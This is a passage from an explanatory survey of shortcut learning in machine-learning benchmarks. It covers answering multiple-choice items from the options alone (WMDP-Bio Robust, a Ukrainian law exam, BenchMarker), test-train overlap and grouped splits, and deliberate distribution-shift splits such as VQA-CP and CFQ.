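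O'Brien and colleagues gave three language models the answer options from WMDP-Bio without the questions. Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.67%, Llama 4 Scout 51.38% and OLMo 2 32B 50.12%. Llama 3.3's training data reportedly end before WMDP came out, so its score probably didn't come from memorizing the test. All three models answered the same 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly. O'Brien and colleagues removed those and named the remaining 868 questions WMDP-Bio Robust.

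If the models had guessed independently and uniformly, each would be right a quarter of the time, and all three would be right on about

1,273 × (1/4)³ ≈ 20 questions.

Each model was right about half the time, so a fairer comparison uses their actual accuracies. If their successes were unrelated, all three would be right on the same 179 or so questions (1,273 × 0.5467 × 0.5138 × 0.5012). The actual number is more than twice that, so the three models tended to succeed on the same questions.

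A question stayed in the robust subset if any one of the three filtering models got it wrong, so some guessable questions may remain. However, the published figures show that these models score close to chance on the remaining questions. Llama 3.3 got 696 questions right, and removing 405 of those leaves 291 correct out of 868, or 34%. The same calculation gives 29% for Llama 4 Scout and 27% for OLMo 2.

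O'Brien and colleagues then tested three of their own models, now with the questions visible. One was trained on unfiltered data. The other two were trained on data filtered to remove texts about biology, one with a weaker filter and the other with a stronger one. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training data | The 405 removed questions | The 868 robust questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 73.3 | 43.2 |
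| Weaker filter | 56.8 | 33.9 |
| Stronger filter | 49.1 | 34.7 |

All three models did much better on the removed questions, which O'Brien and colleagues take as confirmation that the original test has many exploitable patterns. But the stronger filter lowered accuracy by 24 points on the removed questions and by less than 9 on the robust ones. The length of an option has nothing to do with biology, so a model relying on such cues should have lost little. Many of the 405 removed questions probably have options that a model with some knowledge of biology can judge true or false without seeing the question. If so, removing them discarded some real tests of knowledge along with the shortcuts.

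O'Brien and colleagues also tested the models without showing them the options together. They computed the length-corrected probability of each option separately, using the 1,076 questions that make sense in this format. The models trained on filtered data did no better than chance.

### Filtering against a stronger model

Filtering a test until some models score near chance doesn't guarantee that other models will too. Ovcharov tested this on the law exam, a bank of 11,990 questions that Ukraine uses to select judges for its appeal courts. Claude Haiku 4.5 saw only the options of each question, eight times in random order, and Ovcharov dropped the question if Haiku was right five times or more. With the question hidden, Haiku scored 20.4% on the remaining 8,128 questions, while GPT-5.6, which had no part in the filtering, scored 51.5%.

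After the correction for position, only four of eighteen models scored clearly above chance: GPT-5.6 by 26.5 points, Gemini 3.1 Pro by 24.0, GPT-5.4 by 10.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 8.1. The rest were within about 3 points of chance. A filter may therefore work well for most models but fail for the strongest ones, whose scores people usually care about most. WMDP-Bio Robust was filtered with open-weight models from 2024 and 2025, so newer models may well score above chance on its options too.

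Rewriting the wrong options did not solve the problem either. Choices-only accuracy fell to 16.8%, so far below chance that a test-taker can gain by avoiding the option that looks best. LEXam, a set of law questions, was the only exam whose options gave no clue to the answer. It has options such as "i and iii", which refer to statements in the question and mean nothing without it.

The GPT-5.6 result comes from one exam and doesn't show how the model chose its answers. Some of the wrong options misstate the law by a single word, so a model that knows the Ukrainian civil code could reject them without seeing the question. Ovcharov's search of 280,059 legal texts suggests that simple matching isn't the explanation, since picking the option whose opening words appear in a statute got only 12.8% of the questions right.

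### Working out the hidden question

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, argue that when a model answers correctly from the options alone, this need not be a flaw in the test or the model. They ran 12 language models on 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks: ARC, MMLU (college subjects) and SuperGPQA (graduate subjects). Each model answered with and without seeing the question, and with and without first reasoning step by step.

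All the models beat chance with the question hidden, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. Reasoning significantly raised accuracy in 15 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark when the question was hidden, compared with 25 when it was visible. Letting GPT-5 Mini reason for longer raised its accuracy with the question hidden only slightly.

To find out how the models succeeded, one researcher read 180 of their reasoning traces on ARC, half from right answers and half from wrong ones, and classified the strategies. A second researcher independently labelled 20 of the traces and agreed on 93%. In some traces, the model relied on shallow cues, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, it recalled facts, eliminated false statements, noticed what the options had in common, or guessed the question. Given "oil", "coal", "trees" and "aluminum", one model guessed that the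 question was "Which of the following is a renewable resource?" and chose trees.

When a trace guessed a question, the guess matched the real question in meaning 83% of the time if the answer was right and 9% of the time if it was wrong. On MMLU the figures were 77% and 13%. Balepur and colleagues conclude that models often reach correct answers using skills the test is supposed to measure, or other skills such as inferring the most plausible question. On this view, a model that identifies the question about renewable resources and then answers it has shown some knowledge of science.

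The match rates are weaker evidence than they look. They cover only the traces that guess a question, and guessing a question was about as common in failures as in successes. It is also unclear whether the guessed question led the model to its answer. A model that picks "trees" for a poor reason can still make up a fitting question afterwards, and the question will probably be right because the answer is. The reasoning traces did pass some checks, including one in which GPT-5 could predict the model's choice from its trace more than 90% of the time. That shows that the trace fits the answer, but the model may have reached the answer some other way. The researchers treat the traces as soft evidence.

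Memorization is another possible explanation, since a model that saw the test in training could reconstruct the question from its options. None of the guesses used the exact wording of the original, but Balepur and colleagues say they can't rule this out.

The researchers still want test-writers to fix options that contain shallow cues. For example, one question asked which item best demonstrates an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat, and the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. With the question hidden, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the car engine because it was the only item not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the car engine with a gas stove, the model no longer found the answer.

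### BenchMarker

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran et al., 2026) turns this distinction into an automatic test. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet each choose an answer from the options alone and then guess the question. A separate language model call judges whether the guess means the same as the real question. The test combines the three models' results by majority vote and counts an item as having a shortcut only if the models find the right answer but not the right question.

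The three models could answer 83% of TruthfulQA's questions from the options alone, but BenchMarker counts only 6% as shortcuts. It counts 23% on Social IQa, a test of social common sense, and 12% on MMLU.

The 6% is probably too low, because TruthfulQA's options often repeat the question. Anyone who reads "No, water cannot be turned into wine" can guess what the question was, and a model that picked this option only because it was the odd one out would guess it too. BenchMarker would then classify the shortcut as legitimate inference. Human annotators agreed with GPT-5's judgments on 82% of 271 items (calling every item sound would have scored 64%), but they only checked whether the two questions matched. Their agreement doesn't show that models used the guessed question to find the answer.

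The test can also flag items that have no shortcut, since a model that misjudges the question may still pick the right option by luck. In a trial with the full question visible, ten models did worse on the flagged items, scoring 60% against 78% on TruthfulQA and 73% against 77% on average over 12 benchmarks. They should have done better if those items had easy shortcuts. Removing the flagged items left the ranking of the ten models unchanged. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues take the accuracy results as support for their view that choices-only accuracy overstates the problem. The same results would also make sense if BenchMarker often flags the wrong items.

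The 6% and the 68.9% from six surface features are compatible. The 68.9% shows that TruthfulQA's answers contain an artifact, while BenchMarker, the source of the 6%, tries to test whether strong models depend on shortcuts. These models may know enough not to need the negation cue, but a weaker model, or one trained on TruthfulQA, might still use it.

### Taking the options away

Test-makers can avoid much of this uncertainty by hiding the options instead of the question. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* proposes having the model answer in its own words and a second model check whether the answer agrees with a reference answer. Several models changed places in the ranking when tested this way. A smaller change is to keep the options but replace the right one with "none of the others".

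*From Small to Large* (2026) compares the formats for 12 models on four medical benchmarks. Given only the four options, the strongest models could reconstruct about 25% of the hidden questions. When the options were hidden instead, the average gap between small models and larger ones from the same companies grew from 10.1 to 13.4 points, and it grew for all six pairs. The small models may have relied more on cues in the options, but recalling an answer is also harder than recognising one, so the gap might have widened even without such cues.

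## Splits that keep near-copies of test items out of training

Two items in a dataset can be near-copies of each other. They may ask the same question in different words, share an answer, or follow the same template with different names. A random split ignores these links, so it often puts one item of a pair in the training set and the other in the test set. A model can then answer the test item correctly by recalling its near-copy, which is a shortcut if the dataset is meant to test new questions. The share of test items with a near-copy in the training set is called the *test-train overlap*.

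To prevent this, researchers choose a rule for grouping items, then assign each whole group to either the training set or the test set. The ten questions below are five pairs of paraphrases from Natural Questions, a dataset of questions that people typed into a search engine. The pairs come from *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2020).

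| Question | Answer | Random split | Grouped split |
|---|---|---|---|
| who played pink in pink floyd the wall | Bob Geldof | Test | Training |
| who played pink in the movie the wall | Bob Geldof | Training | Training |
| who plays max voice in a goofy movie | Jason Marsden | Training | Test |
| who does max voice in a goofy movie | Jason Marsden | Training | Test |
| where are the cones in the eye located | Retina | Test | Training |
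| where are cone cells located in the eye | Retina | Test | Training |
| who led the conquest of the incas in south america | Francisco Pizarro | Test | Test |
| conquistador who defeated the incan empire in peru | Francisco Pizarro | Test | Test |
| who wrote when a man loves a woman | Andrew Wright | Training | Training |
| who wrote song when a man loves a woman | Andrew Wright | Training | Training |

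A program that stores the training questions with their answers, and can answer only those questions and their paraphrases, would score 50% on this random split and 0% on the grouped one. Of the 210 ways to pick four test questions out of ten, only 10 keep every pair together. The program would average 67% over all 210, because a test question's paraphrase is equally likely to be in any of the nine remaining places, and six of those are in the training set.

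### Repeated questions in three question-answering datasets

Lewis and colleagues measured this overlap in three datasets for open-domain question answering, where a system must answer a factual question without being given a text that contains the answer. They used Natural Questions, TriviaQA (questions from trivia websites) and WebQuestions (questions from a search engine, like those in Natural Questions). The makers of all three had split them at random. None contained exact duplicates.

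For *answer overlap*, the researchers ignored capitals, punctuation and articles, and counted a test question if any of its accepted answers was also an accepted answer in the training set. *Question overlap* needed human judgment, since a program that looks for paraphrases misses some and wrongly matches other questions. For 1,000 random test questions from each dataset, annotators read up to 50 training questions with similar answers and marked any with the same meaning and answer. On 100 questions that two people checked, they agreed 93% of the time.

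| Share of test questions with | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer overlap | 63.6% | 71.7% | 57.9% |
| Question overlap | 32.5% | 33.6% | 27.5% |

TriviaQA's answer overlap is higher partly because it accepts an average of 13.7 answers per question, compared with 1.2 in Natural Questions. The repeated questions were mostly easy to spot, since 81 out of 100 pairs differed by only a word or two.

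Lewis and colleagues then divided the test questions into three classes and scored several models on each. The table gives the percentage of each model's answers on Natural Questions that exactly matched an accepted answer. Fusion-in-Decoder and RAG look up documents before they answer, while T5-11B and BART answer from what they learned in training. The nearest-neighbour program finds the most similar training question and returns that question's answer.

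| Model | All questions | Repeated question | Repeated answer only | No overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion-in-Decoder | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| RAG | 44.5 | 70.7 | 34.9 | 24.8 |
| T5-11B | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Nearest neighbour | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

BART did no better overall than a program that can only repeat stored answers. Repeats of training questions make up 32.5% of the test questions, and BART got 67.6% of them right, so they account for about 22 of its 26.5 points. They account for about 23 of Fusion-in-Decoder's 51.4 points, so more than half of that model's score came from questions it had not seen in training.

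Memorization does not explain the whole drop in scores across the three classes. Lewis and colleagues note that common answers, such as countries and famous people, rarely end up in the no-overlap class. The questions in that class tend to have obscure answers, so they would be harder even for a model that had never seen the training set. Scoring such a model on all three classes would show how much of the gap comes from difficulty alone.

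### Splitting by word

A classifier can learn a shortcut even when training and test items share only one word. *Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?* (Levy, Remus and colleagues, 2015) studies classifiers that take two words and decide whether the first implies the second, as "cat" implies "animal". If many positive training pairs end in "animal", a classifier can learn to accept any pair that ends in "animal" and ignore the first word. The paper calls this *lexical memorization*.

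They first split five datasets at random and trained a classifier using only the identity of the second word in each pair. They compared it with classifiers that also used information about the contexts in which words appear on Wikipedia. The measure was F1, which combines the share of accepted pairs that are correct with the share of correct pairs that the classifier accepts. On BLESS, the largest dataset, both kinds of classifier scored 0.960. On the other four, the context information raised F1 by between 0.07 and 0.16.

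The researchers then divided the vocabulary at random into training words and test words, and kept only pairs whose words were both in the same group. This removed about half of each dataset. The best F1 on BLESS fell to 0.665, but on the other datasets it fell by only 0.03 to 0.05. The comparison is rough because the classifiers used different features before and after the re-split and had less training data after it.

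Two further tests suggest that, despite the small drops, most of the classifiers had not learned the relation between the words. On four of the five datasets, a classifier given only the second word's contexts scored within 0.05 of the best one. Levy and colleagues also made false pairs by combining first and second words from different true pairs, such as "banana" and "animal". The classifiers labelled these false pairs as true about 0.935 times as often as they did the true pairs.

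The explanation Levy and colleagues give is that the classifiers learned whether the second word is a typical category word. They show why for one common design. It represents each word as a vector and judges a new pair (*x*, *y*) by comparing it with stored training pairs (*x*ₛ, *y*ₛ), using

*K* = *x* · *x*ₛ + *y* · *y*ₛ.

The formula compares first words with first words and second words with second words. It has no term *x* · *y*, so the classifier can't detect whether the two words of the new pair are related. Splitting by word stops a classifier from memorizing "animal", but the classifier can still use a cue that works for category words in general.

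### Splitting by query template

Text-to-SQL systems translate an English question into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. "What states border Texas?" and "What states border Massachusetts?" need the same query with one name changed. The usual way of splitting these datasets assigned each question separately, so questions like these could appear in both the training and test sets. In *Improving Text-to-SQL Evaluation Methodology*, Finegan-Dollak, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2018) proposed a *query split*. They replaced the names in every query with variables, then put all questions whose queries had become identical in the same set.

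They also built a baseline that takes a query template from the training set and fills its slots with words from the question. It can't write a new query, so it scored 0 on every query split. The table compares its accuracy on the old *question split* with that of a neural network that writes queries piece by piece and can copy words from the question.

| Dataset | Questions per distinct query | Template baseline, question split | Neural network, question split | Neural network, query split |
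|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advising (university courses) | 21.7 | 80 | 70 | 0 |
| ATIS (flights) | 5.6 | 46 | 51 | 32 |
| GeoQuery (US geography) | 3.6 | 57 | 71 | 20 |
| Scholar (research papers) | 4.2 | 52 | 59 | 5 |
| Academic (research papers) | 1.1 | 0 | 81 | 74 |

On Advising, the baseline beat the neural network on the question split, so a system could score well there without being able to write new queries. In Academic, almost every question has its own query, so its two splits are nearly the same.

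A network could do worse on the query split because it had memorized templates, or because it couldn't reliably combine familiar parts in new ways. For example, a system that has learned to find the courses Professor Smith teaches and the courses that meet on Fridays must now find courses that meet both conditions. The network's outputs give some idea of which explanation fits. On Advising's query split, 675 of its 705 outputs matched some other query in the dataset apart from the names, so it was mostly reusing templates. On ATIS, it got 111 of 347 right, and 162 of its wrong outputs matched no existing template. Some of these were failed attempts to combine familiar parts, while others had small errors such as an extra comma.

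The effect of the split also depends on the notation used for the answers. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues made the same comparison on versions of ATIS and GeoQuery that use a logical notation instead of SQL, and found little difference between the splits. In that notation, "what state has the largest capital" and "which state's capital city is the largest" have different logical forms, although their SQL is the same, so a split by logical form can put one in training and the other in the test set.

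*Battle of the Large Language Models* (2023), which compares large language models on text-to-SQL, still used the query split. *Recent Advances in Text-to-SQL* (2022) describes a stricter split that keeps whole databases out of training. Neither split can remove near-copies from the web text that a language model was trained on before researchers made the split.

### Removing inverse relations from knowledge graphs

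A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, such as (Beethoven, profession, composer). In *link prediction*, a model must fill in a missing entity, such as "composer" in that triple. Researchers long used two datasets for this: FB15k, taken from the fact database Freebase, and WN18, taken from the dictionary database WordNet. Both include many relations along with their inverses. If a training triple lists "flower" as a broader term for "sunflower", a model can reverse it to complete a test triple whose missing entity is a narrower term for "flower".

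Toutanova and Chen (2015), in *Observed versus latent features for knowledge base and text inference*, found that 80.9% of FB15k's test triples connect two entities that some training triple also connects. A simple model that used only these direct connections had a mean reciprocal rank of 79.1, compared with 65.9 for the best of their models that learn a vector for each entity and relation. Mean reciprocal rank is the average of 1 divided by the correct entity's position in the model's list of guesses, here multiplied by 100.

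Their replacement dataset is now known as FB15k-237. They built it in three steps:

1. Keep the 401 most frequent relations.
2. Find relations that share at least 97% of their entity pairs, either in the same order or reversed, and keep one from each such set. This leaves 237 relations.
3. Remove any validation or test triple whose two entities are directly connected in the training set.

On the new dataset, the simple model fell to 6.3 and the best vector model to 26.6. These steps delete triples from both the training and test sets, so some of the vector model's drop may come from having less training data.

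The change also affected which models scored best. *Realistic Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods* (Akrami, Saeef and colleagues, 2020) compared ComplEx with TransE, an older model. On FB15k, ComplEx placed the correct entity in its top ten 83.2% of the time and TransE 62.4%. On FB15k-237, the figures were 42.3% for ComplEx and 47.5% for TransE. Much of the apparent progress on FB15k probably came from better use of inverse relations.

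Removing inverse relations worked less completely on WordNet. In *Convolutional 2D Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, Dettmers, Minervini and colleagues (2017) tested a rule that makes predictions only by reversing training triples. Its mean reciprocal rank, out of 100, was 96.3 on WN18, higher than any model they list, and 1.0 on FB15k-237. They used the FB15k-237 procedure to make a WordNet dataset, WN18RR, but the rule still scored 35 on it, compared with 44 for the best model. The procedure had left in symmetric relations such as "similar to", where swapping the entities in a triple gives another true triple.

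### Copied conversations

Dialogue datasets can contain the same conversation more than once because their makers collected it from several places. *An Empirical Study on the Overlapping Problem of Open-Domain Dialogue Datasets* (Wen, Luo and Mou, 2022) examined DailyDialog, taken from websites for learners of English, and OpenSubtitles, taken from film subtitles. Different websites probably used the same lessons. The makers of OpenSubtitles grouped subtitles by the film's identifier in an online database, but versions of one film can have different identifiers, as the Korean film *My Sassy Girl* and its American remake do.

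Wen and colleagues measured the overlap between two texts *u* and *v* as

*R*(*u*, *v*) = 2 |*u* ∩ *v*| / (|*u*| + |*v*|),

where |*u*| is the number of words in *u* and |*u* ∩ *v*| is the number of words the texts share. They computed this for the line a speaker responds to and for the response, and took the lower value, so that a common opening such as "hello" would not count as a match by itself. By this measure, 23.15% of DailyDialog's test samples and 34.49% of OpenSubtitles' were identical to a training sample.

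They trained a small version of T5 on both datasets and scored it with BLEU-2, which counts the words and word pairs that an output shares with a reference response. After they removed test samples with an overlap above 0.80, the score fell from about 34 to 8 on DailyDialog and from about 15 to 3 on OpenSubtitles. The outputs are also strong evidence of memorization. Given "Nice to see you, Patrick", the model addressed the other speaker as Bob and congratulated him on his team's win, exactly as in the training data.

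Overlap also made published results hard to compare. On OpenSubtitles, the score was still rising after 1,000 passes through the training data, so a model's result depended on when its makers stopped training. Two earlier papers had reported scores of 9.8 and 32.6 on this dataset.

Deleting every copied test sample would have left the test sets small, so Wen and colleagues removed duplicates from the whole collection and then split it again. They treated a full conversation or film as one unit. Their measure works for copied text but would miss many paraphrases. For example, the two questions about the Incas above share only "who", "the" and "in", so their overlap is 0.33.

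### When users repeat questions too

People often ask the same things, and the repeats in Natural Questions and WebQuestions come from real searches, so a test without any overlap can understate how useful a system is. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues accept that the question split is the right measure if a dataset covers everything that users of a database might want to know, because the system then needs to understand different wordings. They recommend reporting results on both the question split and the query split.

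The objection is weaker for knowledge graphs. Freebase added each fact together with its inverse, so nobody would need a model to predict one from the other. Akrami and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using FB15k and WN18. The copied dialogues also result from how people collected the data, and are weak evidence of how often real conversations repeat.

Where users do repeat themselves, reporting each class of overlap separately, as Lewis and colleagues did, lets readers weight the scores to fit their own case. Suppose a share *r* of a service's questions are repeats and the rest have no overlap with the training data. With the Natural Questions scores, T5-11B would beat Fusion-in-Decoder if

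77.2*r* + 9.4(1 − *r*) > 71.3*r* + 34.5(1 − *r*),

which means *r* has to be above about 81%. This threshold is uncertain, because T5-11B's lead on repeats rests on about 325 questions, and the margin of error on a 6-point difference is nearly 7 points if the two scores are treated as independent.

A service with that many repeated questions might not need either model. The nearest-neighbour program answered 69.4% of the repeated questions correctly, close to Fusion-in-Decoder's 71.3%, and it uses far less computation. Scores on new questions therefore better show what a large model adds, even for such a service.

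## Splits that make training and test data differ on purpose

Grouped splits stop a model from recalling near-copies of test items, but a cue found throughout the data still works in both the training and test sets. Researchers can instead divide the items so that a rule that works in training fails in testing. This creates a deliberate *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is tested on. A model that learned the shortcut should then do badly, while one that learned the task should lose little. Some splitting rules target a cue that researchers can name. Others use a model to choose the test items, which makes a drop in score harder to explain.

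### Changing the usual answers in VQA-CP

In visual question answering (VQA), a model receives a photograph and a question about it. Some answers are easy to guess without looking at the photograph. In VQA v1, an early dataset, "tennis" is the most frequent answer to questions that begin "what sport", in both the training and the validation data. In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) re-split VQA v1 and its successor, VQA v2, so that such guesses would fail. They called the new versions VQA-CP, for "changing priors". A prior here is the usual distribution of answers to a type of question.

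1. Pool the training and validation questions. Group those that share both a question type (the first few words, such as "what color is the") and an answer. "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" go together if both answers are "white".
2. Put one unassigned group in the test set.
3. List the words in the test groups' question types and answers that no training group covers yet. Put the unassigned group that covers most of them in the training set.
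4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the test set holds about a third of the data, then add the remaining groups to the training set.

In VQA-CP v1, "tennis" is still the most frequent sport in training, but "skiing" is the most frequent in the test set. VQA-CP v2 has about 438,000 training and 220,000 test questions, and because of step 3, 99% of the content words in the test questions also occur in training.

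Agrawal and colleagues trained each model twice, once on the original training set and once on the new one. The table gives accuracy in percent on the matching test data. SAN and MCB are networks that use the photograph, and MCB won a VQA competition in 2016.

| Model | VQA v2, all | VQA-CP v2, all | VQA v2, yes/no | VQA-CP v2, yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common training answer for the question type | 32.1 | 8.8 | 64.4 | 19.4 |
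| Network that reads only the question | 43.0 | 16.0 | 68.0 | 35.1 |
| SAN | 52.0 | 25.0 | 68.9 | 38.4 |
| MCB | 59.7 | 36.3 | 77.9 | 41.0 |

The yes/no scores are the clearest sign of a shortcut. SAN and MCB both scored below the roughly 50% expected from random guessing, so they must often have given the answer that was common in training. They still used the photographs to some extent, since MCB scored 20 points more than the network that is given only the question.

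Using a prior isn't always a mistake. If a photograph is unclear, "blue" is a sensible answer to a question about the colour of the sky, and Agrawal and colleagues hope that future models will use such knowledge when their confidence is low. Part of the drop may therefore reflect weak vision, which makes low confidence more common.

They also built a model, GVQA, that separates recognising what is in the picture from working out what kind of answer the question needs. It scored 31.3% on VQA-CP v2, 6 points more than SAN, the model they based it on. Nearly all of the gain came from yes/no questions, where GVQA scored 58.0%. On questions with answers other than yes, no or a number, it was ahead by less than half a point, and on the original VQA v2 it scored 4 points lower than SAN.

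### How later methods exploited the split

VQA-CP became the standard test for methods meant to make VQA models rely less on question wording, and scores rose quickly. In *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) argue that much of this progress was an illusion. They call it a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

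They first object that most of the methods relied on knowing how Agrawal and colleagues had built the split. Because whole groups go to one side, an answer that is common in training for some question type is rare in the test, and vice versa. A method can therefore score well by favouring answers that were rare in training for each question type. Some methods did this indirectly, by penalising answers that a model could predict from the question alone. Others used the question's first words directly, and one even used the question-type labels used to make the split.

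The second problem was that VQA-CP has no official validation set, so most researchers used test scores to choose their settings and decide when to stop training. This is bad practice with any test, but it does more harm here because the best settings for the test set can differ greatly from the best ones for data like the training set. After enough tuning, a method can end up inverting the answers even if nobody designed it to.

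Researchers also needed to show that their methods still worked on ordinary data, and they usually tested this by retraining the model on VQA v2. That dataset pairs each question with two images that have different answers, so "yes" and "no" are about equally common and inverting them changes little. Retraining therefore hid how much the inversion hurt accuracy on ordinary data. To measure this, Teney and colleagues set aside 8,000 random questions from the VQA-CP training data and scored the same trained model on those and on the test set.

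They then built some deliberately useless methods. One looks only at the question type and picks an answer at random, with

*p*(answer | type) ∝ 1 / count(answer, type),

where the count comes from the training set. If "no" occurs 900 times for some type and "yes" 100 times, it answers "yes" nine times out of ten. Another method takes an ordinary trained network and forbids it to give its favourite answer. A third, closer to published work, shows the network each training question a second time with an unrelated photograph, and penalises it for giving the right answer. The table gives accuracy in percent.

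| Method | Test, yes/no | Test, number | Test, other | Test, all | Held-out training questions, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best published score in each column | 72.8 | 31.1 | 47.2 | 52.0 | |
| Inverted random answers | 83.3 | 49.3 | 0.0 | 31.8 | 24.4 |
| Ordinary network | 43.0 | 12.2 | 44.0 | 38.8 | 64.7 |
| Ordinary network, favourite answer forbidden | 82.4 | 27.6 | 22.3 | 40.6 | 30.9 |
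| Network with random-photograph penalty | 83.9 | 41.6 | 44.2 | 55.4 | 54.2 |

Random answers beat every published method on yes/no and number questions without using the photograph. The random-photograph penalty gave the best overall score, but it lowered the network's score on the held-out questions by 10 points and barely raised its score on the "other" questions. Teney and colleagues chose the strength of this penalty on the test set, a practice they criticise. With a weaker penalty, and training on "other" questions alone, the test score rose from 46.0% to 48.0% while the held-out score fell from 59.1% to 56.9%. They think this small gain may be real.

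They still consider VQA-CP useful and give rules for using it:

- Score one trained model on both the test set and a random 8,000 questions held out from the VQA-CP training data, instead of retraining it on VQA v2.
- Base conclusions on the "other" questions, which are hard to get right by guessing.
- Tune the baseline as carefully as the new method, check that a penalty's effect grows with its strength, and average small gains over several training runs.

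For new datasets, they recommend several splits that cover different cues and range from no shift to an extreme one, because a trick that suits one split is less likely to work on all of them. They also recommend reporting several scores instead of a single total, and testing models on questions or images edited so that the answer changes.

The critique mainly concerns methods designed for VQA-CP and doesn't undermine the original finding about ordinary models. The held-out questions give better evidence for that finding because they allow a single trained model to be compared on both kinds of data, whereas Agrawal and colleagues compared networks trained on different data. The ordinary network in the table scored 64.7% on held-out questions like those in its training set and 38.8% on the test set. On "other" questions, it fell from 55.7% to 44.0%.

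### New combinations of familiar parts

A split can also keep the parts of a question familiar and change how they combine. The query split of Finegan-Dollak and colleagues attempted this, but it only guarantees that no whole query template appears in both the training and test data. In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) measure how much the combinations differ, then search for a split that makes the difference as large as possible.

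Their dataset, Compositional Freebase Questions (CFQ), has 239,357 questions such as "Which costume designer of [E.T.] married [Mannequin]'s cinematographer?" The task is to translate each question into a database query. A program generated all the questions and queries from 443 rules and recorded which rules it used for each one. Keysers and colleagues call the individual rules *atoms* and their combinations *compounds*.

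To compare two distributions *P* and *Q*, they use the Chernoff coefficient,

*C*<sub>α</sub>(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *p*<sub>*k*</sub><sup>α</sup> *q*<sub>*k*</sub><sup>1−α</sup>,

where *p*<sub>*k*</sub> and *q*<sub>*k*</sub> are the shares of atom or compound *k*. The coefficient is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. With *P* as the training set and *Q* as the test set,

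atom divergence = 1 − *C*<sub>0.5</sub>, computed over atoms

compound divergence = 1 − *C*<sub>0.1</sub>, computed over compounds.

Because α is low for compounds, whether a test compound appears in training at all matters much more than how often it appears.

A toy case with four atoms shows how this works. Suppose every question has one of two patterns, "Who … ?" or "Did … ?", and one of two verbs, "direct" or "produce". If we ignore the names of people and films, these atoms form four compounds. The table gives the share of each in percent.

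| Split | Set | Who + direct | Who + produce | Did + direct | Did + produce | Compound divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same mix | Training | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| | Test | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | |
| Half new | Training | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0.46 |
| | Test | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | |
| All new | Training | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 1 |
| | Test | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 | |
| New frequencies only | Training | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 0.07 |
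| | Test | 10 | 40 | 40 | 10 | |

Atom divergence is 0 in all four splits, because each pattern and each verb occurs in half of the questions on both sides. In the half-new split, only "Who + direct" and "Did + produce" contribute to the coefficient, so the compound divergence is

1 − 2 × (0.5<sup>0.1</sup> × 0.25<sup>0.9</sup>) ≈ 0.46.

In the last split, the frequencies change a lot, but the divergence is small because every test compound also occurs in training. With α = 0.5, the divergence would be 0.20.

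Real questions contain many overlapping compounds, so Keysers and colleagues give less weight to those that nearly always occur inside one larger compound. Their algorithm starts with empty training and test sets and adds questions to them in turn, each time picking the question that brings both divergences closest to their targets. It sometimes removes a question to escape a dead end. A *maximum compound divergence* (MCD) split has the highest compound divergence the algorithm can reach with an atom divergence of at most 0.02.

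The three MCD splits of CFQ have compound divergences of about 0.7. Splitting CFQ by query template, as Finegan-Dollak and colleagues did with other datasets, gives a divergence of only 0.008, so most combinations smaller than a template still appear in both the training and test sets.

Keysers and colleagues trained three kinds of neural network from scratch. All three scored between 97% and 99% on a random split but averaged between 15% and 19% on the MCD splits, even with about 96,000 training questions. Across splits with different divergences, compound divergence explained 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy. Test questions in the MCD splits are also longer on average than training questions, but differences in length explained less of the variation, 11% to 22%. The most common error was to leave out part of the question. For a question about a person who "executive produced and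 edited" some films, the best network left "executive produced" out of its query.

This is stronger evidence than a drop on natural data would be. The rules of CFQ work the same way in every context, so a model that had learned them could answer the test questions. The result shows that the networks had learned something narrower that was enough for a random split, though it doesn't show exactly what. *-CFQ* (2020), a follow-up on the effect of more training data, reports that networks designed to handle new combinations also lose accuracy as compound divergence increases.

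Keysers and colleagues also foresaw the tuning problem that later affected VQA-CP. They chose their settings on a random split and advise others to do the same, because a validation set with the same shift as the test set leaks information about the test set.

Pretrained language models do much better. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, fine-tuned two models from 2024 on CFQ. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 81.1% on the three MCD splits, and Qwen 2.5 7B averaged 78.7%. Further training that rewarded only the finished query raised these averages by 2 to 3 points. When the fine-tuned models got a new combination wrong, they often reproduced a structure common in the training data, direct evidence of the shortcut these splits are designed to expose.

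Some of the improvement since 2019 may come from pretraining data, which can include database queries with the "new" combinations or even CFQ itself. Scores also depend on how a model is made to solve the problems. On SCAN, a simpler dataset of commands such as "turn left twice and jump", Llama scored 11.9% after fine-tuning when the test commands were longer than the training ones. But *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022) cites a score of 99.7% on SCAN for prompting a model to break each problem into simpler ones and solve them in order.

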